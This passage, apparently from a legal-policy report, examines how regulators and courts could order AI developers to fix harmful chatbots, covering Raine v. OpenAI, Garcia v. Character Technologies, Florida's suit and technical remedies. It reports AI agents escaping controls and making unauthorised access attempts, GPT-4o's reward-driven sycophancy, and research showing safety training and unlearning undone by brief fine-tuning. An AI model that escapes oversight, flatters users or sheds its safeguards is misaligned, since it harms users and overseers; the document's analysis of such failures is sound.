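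Current FTC leaders have shown less enthusiasm for restricting AI companies. In December 2025, they cancelled a 2024 order that had stopped Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool, from selling a service for generating customer reviews. They decided that the original complaint had not shown a breach of the law and that the order unjustifiably burdened AI innovation. The order did not require Rytr to delete a model, but its cancellation suggests that a remedy ordered by a regulator may last only as long as the agency still agrees with it.

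### Anthropic's withdrawn models

The strongest American action so far came from the Commerce Department, which controls exports of sensitive technology. On 12 June 2026, it used those controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), a Lawfare analysis, argues that the government now in effect licenses new models, even though an executive order that June disclaimed any licensing requirement.

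Export-control law aims to keep technology from people and countries that might use it against American interests, so the department does not need to prove that a model has hurt anyone or that its developer was careless. Deliberately violating an order is a crime under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. A manager at Anthropic who knowingly defied such an order could have faced a much harsher penalty than any in the AI Act.

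The withdrawal shows that a government can quickly take a leading model away from its users, which is useful if people are in immediate danger. But it is a poor precedent for remediation. Export-control law gives officials no procedure for finding out why a model caused harm, setting a standard for the repair or compensating victims. It also exempts their decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency in court. A developer might obey an unjustified order because it had no practical way to contest it, and the public might never learn whether the model had become safer.

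### What reformers have proposed

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in 2026 by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require transparency reports, incident reports and independent audits, according to Slabe. He thinks these would improve matters but would not mark anyone's conduct as wrong. They would not correct a model either, although an audit might give a court or regulator the evidence needed for a specific order.

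Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026. He proposed compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators working inside the leading developers. The government could block training it considered too risky, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

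Amodei's plan is mainly meant to prevent a disaster, so it resembles a safety inspector's power to stop a dangerous machine more than Fisse and Braithwaite's scheme. It could still help after a death, because evaluators already working inside Fenwick would understand its testing far better than a monitor who arrived after the order. But blocking Fenwick's next training run would not protect people still using the current model. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let the big developers shape the rules in their own favour. A legislature could reduce that risk by letting the government choose the evaluators.

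### Which laws punish disobedience?

In the table, a "second-stage offence" means disobeying an order to correct or withdraw a model or product. Only export-control law clearly makes such disobedience a crime in its own right, but its orders are not designed to correct the causes of a harm. The EU's orders are much better suited to remediation, but disobeying them leads to administrative fines.

| Power | Who can act, and when | What they can order | Second-stage offence? |
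|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | The Commission, where necessary and appropriate. It needs an evaluation showing serious concern about systemic risk before it can require safety measures. | Safety measures, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Civil equivalent: a fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU, products built on the company's own model | The AI Office, after finding a breach of the Act | Correction by a deadline, withdrawal or recall | Civil equivalent: the same maximum fine, plus daily payments |
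| California, SB 53 | The Attorney General, after a breach of the duties to publish, report or follow a framework | No correction or withdrawal under SB 53 itself | No. The $1 million penalty is for the original breach. |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The Attorney General or the Department of Financial Services, after a breach of mainly transparency duties | Possibly an injunction to comply with those duties | No specific offence, but disobeying an injunction would be contempt |
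| US, Federal Trade Commission | The FTC, after an unfair or deceptive practice or a breach of certain other laws | Deletion of data and models, or a ban on a use of AI | Civil equivalent: daily penalties, or contempt if a court made the order |
| US, export controls | The Commerce Department, on national security or foreign policy grounds | Restrictions that can force a developer to withdraw a model | Yes: fines, and prison for individuals, if the violation is deliberate |

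## What are courts being asked to order after deaths linked to chatbots?

Bereaved families and the state of Florida have asked American courts to make chatbot developers check users' ages, alert parents, block certain answers and submit to outside audits. They rely mostly on ordinary consumer and product liability law, because the laws written for AI do little after a single death. No court appears to have ordered any of these changes after a death. The companies have made some of the changes anyway, and one has since gone bankrupt.

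### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court that August. They allege that ChatGPT, then running on the GPT-4o model, discussed suicide methods with their son, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help him write a note. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone.

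As well as damages, the Raines want an injunction that would make OpenAI:

- verify the age of ChatGPT's users;
- require parental consent for minors and give their parents controls;
- end a conversation automatically when it turns to methods of self-harm or suicide;
- tell parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts;
- make ChatGPT refuse questions about those methods, in a way that users cannot get round;
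- warn users about the risk of psychological dependence;
- stop marketing ChatGPT to minors without safety disclosures;
- accept quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

Together these would make a fairly complete remediation order, but they leave out two important steps. The Raines do not ask OpenAI to find out why nobody acted on the flagged messages, or to discipline whoever was responsible. Fisse and Braithwaite would have started with those steps. If the flags went to a system that no employee was watching, new refusals would not fix that.

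OpenAI has already done part of what the Raines want. About a month after they sued, it introduced parental controls, which can alert a parent if a teenager seems to be in serious distress. It began estimating users' ages in January 2026 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following month. But the alerts work only if parent and child link their accounts, and OpenAI remains free to withdraw any of these measures. An injunction that named GPT-4o would have lost most of its purpose within six months of the lawsuit, so a court would do better to describe the behaviour it wants to prevent, whichever model ChatGPT uses.

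In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use and bypassed its safeguards, that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. No court appears to have ruled yet on the changes his parents want.

OpenAI's defence depends partly on the way American courts have traditionally treated suicide, as the person's own independent act, which breaks the causal link between an earlier wrong and the death. The usual reply is that the act does not break the link if the risk of that act is what made the company's conduct careless. A hospital that leaves a suicidal patient unsupervised, for example, cannot blame the patient for the suicide. Whether a chatbot developer is in a similar position depends on what it knew, and the 377 flags,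 if the Raines can prove them, may matter more on that question than anything ChatGPT wrote.

Causation would be even harder to prove in a criminal court. In 2007, the House of Lords held that a man who supplied a prepared syringe of heroin was not guilty of manslaughter, because the buyer, an informed adult, had freely chosen to inject it. A British prosecutor would face the same argument after an adult chatbot user's suicide, though that argument is weaker if the user was a child or seriously ill. Massachusetts courts, by contrast, upheld the involuntary manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who at 17 had pressed her boyfriend in calls and messages to go through with suicide.

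Reactive fault does not solve this problem, because the prosecutor still has to prove that the company's operations caused the harm. That was easy with Calder's press, but with a chatbot, the user's decision comes between the conversation and the death. A legislature could require proof only that the chatbot materially contributed to the death. That lower standard would be hard to justify for a manslaughter conviction, but it is easier to justify when the only result is an order to investigate and make repairs.

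Parents who can prove causation may still not be entitled to an injunction, because a past death does not by itself show that they face a future wrong. The Raines have partly avoided this problem by also suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets someone who has lost money through an unfair business practice seek an order that protects the public. The price of a ChatGPT subscription could count as such a loss. In other states, a family may find it much easier to win compensation than an order requiring the developer to make changes.

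### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented personalities. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, filed a federal lawsuit against the developer, Character Technologies, its founders, and Google, which had licensed its technology. Besides damages, she asked the court to order filters for harmful content, warnings to parents and limits on using children's data in training. She also asked for "algorithmic disgorgement", which means deleting models built from improperly used data, as the Federal Trade Commission has made several companies do.

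The company argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred her claims. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of them to proceed. She was "not prepared" to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech, because the defendants had not explained why words a language model strings together should count as speech. But she accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. She also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product, as long as her claims concerned design defects, such as a failure to check users' ages, and not the ideas its characters expressed.

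Conway's distinction between design and ideas would help a court decide what it can safely order. Age checks, alerts to parents and outside audits govern how the company runs its service. A judge would have to take more care with a list of forbidden answers, even if the chatbot has no right to speak, because the list controls what people can learn from it. Adults have a right to read about suicide, and a badly written ban could stop ChatGPT from discussing prevention or helping a bereaved parent.

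However, the right to free speech does not protect every harmful conversation. Carter argued that the First Amendment protected her words, but the Massachusetts courts rejected this because she had used them to commit a crime. It is less clear how this applies to a chatbot, which has no intention of its own, and Conway's ruling leaves the question open. The ruling does not bind other judges, and an appeal court will not review it because the case settled in January 2026.

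Character Technologies and Google settled with Garcia and with families in three other states on undisclosed terms. If Character Technologies promised the families any reforms, the public cannot check whether it carried them out. Its most important known change came earlier, in November 2025, when it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. The ban went further than many of Garcia's requests, but no public order required the company to keep it.

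Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Users' chats were among the assets it could sell, and 42 state attorneys general objected to their sale, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, about 3% of what the company had once been worth. A court must still approve the sale. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promises that the service will keep running and that the buyer will receive user data, but not the accounts or data of anyone under 18.

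Leaving out those accounts protects the children who had them, but it does not stop the new owner from admitting other children. American bankruptcy law often lets a buyer take a company's assets free of claims against the old owner, so a private promise to Garcia might bind only a company that no longer runs the app. The sale may also raise too little to pay for much reform, especially after other creditors take their share.

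A public order would be more durable, though not completely secure. Bankruptcy suspends most private lawsuits, but government authorities can usually go on seeking injunctions to protect public safety. Courts can sometimes enforce an existing order against a successor that knew about the order when it bought the business. To avoid a dispute over this, a judge could state in a remediation order that it applies to any buyer, and require the company to warn the authorities before it sells the product. For Character.AI, the simplest option is for the bankruptcy court to approve the sale on condition that the buyer keeps the age limit.

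### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. A year later, Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after authorities said ChatGPT had played a part in the attack. OpenAI denies responsibility for the shooting and says it is cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The investigation was still under way on 1 June 2026, and the state does not appear to have charged the company.

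The attribution problem would be severe for prosecutors. Helping someone commit murder normally requires intending to help, and probably no one at OpenAI intended to help the gunman or even knew of him. Under reactive fault, prosecutors would focus instead on how OpenAI responded when it learned about the conversations, but they would still have to show that the conversations contributed to the deaths.

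The same dispute has reached the civil courts. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a lawsuit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow of a man killed in the attack claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, and has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

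A duty to warn would be demanding, because OpenAI would have to distinguish a planned attack from a novelist's research or idle curiosity among a vast number of conversations. This difficulty is less of an objection to an order than to a claim for damages. To award damages, a court has to decide that OpenAI should have acted before this shooting. But it could order OpenAI to send certain conversations to trained reviewers from now on without deciding whether OpenAI should have done so in 2025.

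### Florida's lawsuit

On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, brought a separate civil case against five OpenAI companies and Altman. When he announced it, he accused them of suppressing internal safety warnings. The case has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, and the state wants damages, the surrender of profits and up to $10,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

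The size of that penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation. If the court counted one violation for each of a million users in Florida, the maximum would be $10 billion. If it instead counted misleading advertisements and found 50, the maximum would be $500,000.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT has aided mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and made children addicted, while OpenAI advertised it as safe and reliable. It also alleges that tens of thousands of its Florida users are under 13. The state seeks to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that he chose which features went into the product.

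Florida wants the court to make OpenAI obey the state's consumer protection law, stop the practices described in the complaint and "abate" a public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or comfort, such as a factory's pollution of a river. To abate it, the defendant has to remove the cause. The nuisance claim is the closest of Florida's claims to court-ordered remediation, since it requires neither a criminal conviction nor proof that any particular person will be harmed next. But courts disagree about whether nuisance law covers products. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, because it thought nuisance law was a poor way to regulate the sale of a lawful product.

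An attorney general has other advantages over a bereaved family. The state does not have to show that it will be a victim itself, and it can ask for changes that protect everyone in Florida. It also has less reason to accept money in return for keeping the terms secret, which is how Garcia's case ended. But an attorney general is a politician and may prefer a dramatic request to one that a judge is likely to grant.

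### Does federal law get in the way?

OpenAI moved Florida's case to a federal court. The state called the company's arguments for the move "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused it of trying to delay the litigation, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September, after more than three months of litigation without a decision on whether ChatGPT was dangerous. The judge found no federal jurisdiction over state consumer claims that rely on a breach of a federal law, and decided that "complete preemption" did not apply, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

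Pre-emption is the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Complete pre-emption is a rare form in which federal law governs a subject so completely that a state claim becomes a federal one. The judge decided which court should hear the case, but OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law bars particular claims.

It may try this with Florida's allegations about children's data. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) bars states from imposing liability inconsistent with its rules. Florida cites COPPA as a standard but sues only under state law. In *Jones v. Google*, a federal appeals court in California held that state duties matching COPPA's are not inconsistent with it, so states may enforce them. The Florida court does not have to follow that decision, but its reasoning would support an order against collecting data from children under 13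 without parental consent.

OpenAI could raise a broader objection under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. It could argue that ChatGPT only rearranges information from its users and training data. That argument seems weak because ChatGPT composes its own answers. During a 2023 Supreme Court hearing about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content would probably fall outside the protection, but the Court did not decide the point.

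President Trump has also opposed state regulation of AI. In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and Florida is mostly using consumer and injury laws that apply to every business. Congress could create a much more serious obstacle by passing a law that protects developers from such claims.

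### The motion to stop new models

On 28 September 2026, less than three weeks after news that the case was returning to state court, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, which would apply until the court decided the case. It would stop OpenAI and Altman from developing new AI models without outside guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) describes the other requests, which include keeping minors off ChatGPT and making it behave less like a person.

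| What Florida wants | Main difficulty for a court |
|---|---|
| No new models without independent safety guardrails | The court has to define a "new model" and a "guardrail", and the work takes place outside Florida. |
| No minors in Florida on ChatGPT | OpenAI has to establish users' ages, and teenagers lose access to a great deal of harmless information. |
| No data collection from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards | OpenAI may dispute which users it knows to be under 13. |
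| No misrepresentation of ChatGPT's safety, reliability or accuracy | A general ban mostly repeats existing law, so the court has to identify the false claims. |
| Limits on ChatGPT's human-like manner, including first-person language | The order would control the chatbot's choice of words. |
| No prolonging of conversations to keep users engaged | A useful follow-up question can look the same as an attempt to hold someone's attention. |

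Florida supports its most drastic request mainly with evidence unrelated to the shooting. It cites incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped their controls, such as the Hugging Face attack, attempted hacks of US government websites and unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. It also cites a news report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that most of the cases investigated so far are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

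Florida's request to keep minors off ChatGPT fits its allegations about children, but it would not have prevented the shooting either, since the accused man was 20. To correct the conditions that led to the two deaths, the state would need to ask how OpenAI detects users who are planning violence, who reviews their conversations and when the company calls the police.

Florida argues that OpenAI has in effect agreed to the order, because its leaders have called for government controls on AI. In the motion, the state's lawyers write of OpenAI and Altman, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". That distinction is fair, because a developer can sincerely support a rule that slows everyone down and still object to an order that stops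 only that developer.

Shortly before the motion, OpenAI had announced that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The pause makes the order look less urgent, but a company can usually end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. A judge could write OpenAI's conditions for resuming training into a temporary order. That order would let Florida enforce the conditions, and it would burden OpenAI little if the company already intended to keep its promise.

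A claimant who wants a court order before trial normally has to show that waiting would cause serious harm that money cannot repair. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to block a Minnesota law against "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude pictures of real people. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports that Judge Donovan Frank refused in September 2026 because xAI had not shown immediate, irreparable harm, and that he did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment. If the Florida court applies a similar test, the state will probably do better with evidence that children are being harmed now than with warnings about models OpenAI has yet to build.

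The ban on minors still raises a constitutional problem. In 2011, the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children, because minors have free speech rights too. In 2025, it upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. ChatGPT has many uses that no state could forbid a 16-year-old, such as help with algebra, so a complete ban is harder to defend than an age check combined with restrictions on dangerous conversations.

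Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the motion as under deliberation and records no later ruling.

### One state, one worldwide product

A company can often change a product in one state without changing it elsewhere. Ticong (2026) reported in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had already changed in Minnesota before Frank's ruling. OpenAI could similarly apply stricter age checks to people in Florida. Some users would disguise their location, but the order would still reach most users there.

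Training is different because a ban on it can't be limited to one state. If a judge in Highlands County blocked a training run in California or Texas, people in every other state and country would have to wait for the model too. A court with authority over a company can order it to act, or to stop acting, outside the state. The Supreme Court also decided in 2023 that California could ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though most of the farmers affected were in other states. But that law regulated meat sold in California, while Florida wants to control development itself, whether or not OpenAI ever offers the resulting model there.

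A narrower order could bar OpenAI from offering a new model in Florida until an independent evaluator had tested it. This would be much easier to defend, and OpenAI might decide to have every model tested that way rather than exclude millions of customers. But it would not address escapes by agents during internal testing, which are Florida's main evidence for controlling development. The state would have a stronger case for that control if it could show that OpenAI's tests had harmed people or computers in Florida.

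### How specific does an order have to be?

Florida's court rules require an injunction to describe what it forbids in reasonable detail, without referring to another document. An order to use "independent safety guardrails" would fail this test unless the court explained who counts as independent and what the guardrails must achieve. Without that explanation, OpenAI could hire a friendly consultant, install a weak filter and plausibly claim to have complied.

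In 2018, the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, cancelled a Federal Trade Commission order because it was too vague. The commission had told LabMD, a medical testing company, in 2016 to set up a "reasonably designed" data security programme after a file with patients' details leaked. The court found that the commission had demanded a complete overhaul but said very little about how to carry it out, so a judge enforcing the order would have ended up managing the company's data security. A state court does not have to follow that decision, but OpenAI would certainly cite it.

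Most of the Raines' requests are clearer, because a court can tell whether a monitor has completed four audits in a year or whether OpenAI alerts parents. Their demand for refusals that users cannot get around is less suitable, because a single user who got around them could put OpenAI in contempt even if the company had done everything possible. A judge could instead require OpenAI to meet a stated success rate in tests that an outsider designs.

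In April 2026, a Californian court made a specific order about ChatGPT in a case that involved no death. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleged that the chatbot had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions, and that he had used it to produce dozens of fake psychological reports about her and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues. In the *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), she asked the court to make OpenAI cut off his access and ensure that he had not opened new accounts. She also wanted a warning if he tried to use ChatGPT again, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access by Mentally Ill* (2026).

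Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported that, within days of the lawsuit, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the alleged stalker's account suspended until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer injunction. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so it could comply by leaving it locked, and anyone with access to the company's records could confirm that it had. Keeping the man from opening another account would have been much harder, since he could use a different email address. The order also left ChatGPT unchanged, so it could not protect anyone from another user whose delusions the chatbot encouraged.

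## What could a developer be ordered to change in a model or its deployment?

Judge Kahn ordered that one man's account stay locked, which is among the smallest changes a court can demand of an AI developer. A court could also order changes to who may use a product, to the safeguards around its model, to the model itself, or to how the company decides what to release. Changes to access or safeguards can often take effect within days. Changes to the model usually take longer and have less predictable side effects. They can make a dangerous answer much rarer without ruling it out.

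### How OpenAI withdrew a flattering model

In April 2025, OpenAI made several of these changes within a week, without a court order. It had updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

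OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The fault came from post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from its main body of data. OpenAI had started rewarding the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people often like being agreed with. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the training signal that limited flattery.

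A court could reasonably expect the same speed from another developer only if that developer still has an earlier version that is safe to run. If the dangerous behaviour has been there from the start, the developer has no safe version to restore.

### Who may use the system

A developer can suspend an account or cut off a business customer the same day. Excluding a whole group, such as children, is harder because the developer first has to work out who belongs to it.

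OpenAI set out a plan to estimate users' ages in September 2025 and started using the system on 20 January 2026, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). When the estimate is uncertain, the user gets the under-18 version, which adults can leave by proving their age. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes what teenagers have received since August. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their accounts can also set quiet hours.

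Any age check will make mistakes. OpenAI admitted in its original plan that even the most advanced systems "will sometimes struggle to predict age". *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a guide to court orders against social media and chatbot companies, points out that software estimating age from a face may be unable to tell a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old. Asking for identity documents shuts out people who have none. The guide recommends measuring both how many children get through and how many adults the system wrongly turns away, since a developer can easily improve one figure by worsening the other.

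The protections also have to take effect when a family needs them. The Family Online Safety Institute tested OpenAI's earlier parental controls in November 2025 and found weak age checks and delayed enforcement, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. That test came before the teenage version, but OpenAI still warns that some changes to the controls apply only to new conversations. A child could therefore continue a dangerous conversation under the old settings after a parent had changed them. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky support a separate version for minors but want evidence that its protections work.

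An order restricting access also burdens people who were never in danger. Adults may have to hand over sensitive documents, and teenagers who lose access to one chatbot may move to another with fewer protections.

### Safeguards around the model

Safeguards change what happens before or after the model answers, without altering the model itself. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that passes individual messages on sensitive subjects to a model designed to handle them more carefully, according to Nick Turley, its head of ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025). A developer that already has a suitable filter or second model can often make such a change within days.

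These safeguards depend on finding the dangerous conversations, which are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations that contain explicit signs of possible suicidal plans or intent.

Suppose the same is true of a smaller app with 10 million weekly users, so that 15,000 of them are at risk. Its filter catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Every week it would flag 13,500 people correctly and about 99,850 wrongly, so only about one alert in eight would be correct. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each person flagged, the company would need about 236 full-time reviewers. The company could make the filter less sensitive, but the filter would then miss more people who needed help.

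An order for human review should say which alerts a person must read and how quickly. Otherwise the company could comply by running a filter whose warnings nobody reads. Human review also exposes very private conversations to strangers, and some people who know this may stop confiding in the chatbot, or in anyone.

### Instructions and memory

Editing the system prompt is the quickest way to change how a model behaves, and OpenAI did so that Sunday night to limit the harm until it could replace the model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) warns that such instructions may not work in practice. They are also imprecise. An instruction never to discuss death, for example, might stop the chatbot from helping someone write a eulogy.

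Chapman and colleagues suggest that courts could limit how chatbots store and use memories, particularly those of children. Memories are information that a product saves from earlier conversations and gives to the model in later ones. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's flattery worse, though the company had no evidence of a general effect.

Banning all memory of past conversations could make a chatbot more dangerous. A question about medicines may look harmless unless the model has a record that the same person talked about suicide last week. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time about earlier signs of danger. In difficult tests that ran across several conversations, OpenAI's changes improved the rate of safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and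 self-harm, and by 52% where the user might harm someone else. These are relative gains, and OpenAI does not give the underlying rates, so a 39% gain could mean a rise from 50% to about 70%, or from 70% to about 97%.

The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors, and an error could make ChatGPT treat a healthy user as suicidal. A court that restricts memory should still let the developer keep short-lived safety summaries, and should give users a way to have mistakes corrected.

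### Post-training

If the model itself tends to respond badly, the developer can train it further. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, then has the model write its own and rewards the better ones.

OpenAI updated its model to respond better to users in distress, with help from more than 170 mental health clinicians. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) dates the update to 3 October 2025, seven weeks after the version OpenAI compared it with, although the work had begun earlier. OpenAI estimates that responses falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new model responded as intended 91% of the time, up from 77%.

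OpenAI chose those conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. Still, months of work by a leading developer did not eliminate the problem. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was acceptable. A court that ordered "safe" responses without defining "safe" would be requiring something experts often disagree about.

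Safeguards are especially hard to maintain in long conversations. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly recommend a helpline at first but give an answer that broke the company's rules many messages later, as *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* reported. By October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations.

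Later training can undo this kind of repair. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews evidence that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a model's answer. A model may have learned to begin with a refusal, while what it would say after those first words is nearly unchanged.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested this by training a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 until it refused every harmful request in a standard set, then training it on just 100 harmless examples. Afterward, the model failed to refuse 67% of the same requests. Using 5,000 examples raised the figure only to 68%.

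*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports more mixed results. The researchers used a new method to make several models safer, then trained them on 400 harmless conversations. One model's score for harmful answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.09 to 0.83. But when they did the same to a Llama 3 model that had been through Meta's own safety training, its score stayed at 0.12.

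Both experiments used small models, and a developer that updates its own model can repeat the safety training each time. But a repair made under a court order would probably be recent and narrow, like the safety training the researchers added, which further training on harmless data completely removed. The court should have the repair retested after every update rather than assume it will last as well as the developer's original safety training.

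Extra safety training can also make a model too cautious. A chatbot that has learned to avoid the subject of overdoses may refuse to answer a nurse, or a parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets.

### Removing particular knowledge

A court might prefer that the developer remove all dangerous information from the model. Researchers call attempts to do this machine unlearning. It is difficult because training spreads information across billions of numbers instead of storing it in separate entries that an engineer can find and delete.

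Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal from suppression. To remove data, the developer trains a new model without it. To suppress it, the developer adjusts the existing model, or puts a filter around it, so that certain answers become less likely. Suppression is much cheaper, and most unlearning in language models is suppression, but the model may still contain the knowledge.

Even true removal may not have the intended result, because models can derive information that was not in their training data. Bogen and colleagues describe an image generator that was trained without unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse but could still draw him, because the data included people's own photographs of the character. Removing everything that could help someone make a poison might mean removing high school chemistry. A user can also type in the missing information and ask the model to explain it.

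Recent experiments suggest that suppressed knowledge comes back easily:

- *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which further training recovered more than 88% of what leading methods had supposedly erased.
- *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that training on as few as 10 unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that one well-known method had suppressed.
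- *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that beat seven others at forgetting in a standard test, but it too suffered when the researchers trained the model on the forgotten material again.

Harmless new text can revive what a model was supposed to have forgotten, even when the text is about a different subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax, the way sentences are built, as a hidden reason for this.

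Unlearning can also worsen answers unrelated to the danger. The survey describes models that learn to treat words from the forgotten material as triggers, so a harmless question containing one gets a worse answer.

Unlearning would also target the wrong problem in most deaths linked to chatbots. A chatbot that tells someone their family would be better off without them is not relying on a dangerous fact. Unlearning makes more sense for a model that gives out instructions for a weapon, and even then the order should include a filter. Bogen and colleagues think courts should ask whether the developer took reasonable steps, instead of expecting perfect results.

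### Retraining or deleting the model

Retraining from scratch is the only sure way to remove the influence of particular data from a large model, provided the developer can find every copy of that data. Retraining a leading model usually takes months and can be prohibitively expensive. It can also introduce new faults, because training involves chance, and two models trained on the same data may answer the same question differently. A court would need strong evidence that the data caused the harm before ordering retraining.

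Retraining a model without the bad data takes much less work if that data was added late in training. The contractor that worked on Harker's pharmacy app, for example, could go back to Fenwick's original model and repeat only its own training, without the old medicine leaflets. Developers should therefore keep copies of a model from each stage of training, and a court could order them to do so.

Withdrawing a model protects the public as soon as the developer switches it off. Deleting the model, which the Federal Trade Commission has required of some companies, also prevents the developer from using it again. But Chapman and colleagues warn that it is technically difficult to confirm that a company has destroyed every copy and everything derived from the model, and that enforcement agencies often lack the staff to check.

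After a death, deleting the model could also destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. Investigators may need to run it to find out why it answered as it did. In most cases, a court should order the developer to withdraw the model and store a copy securely.

### Release procedures

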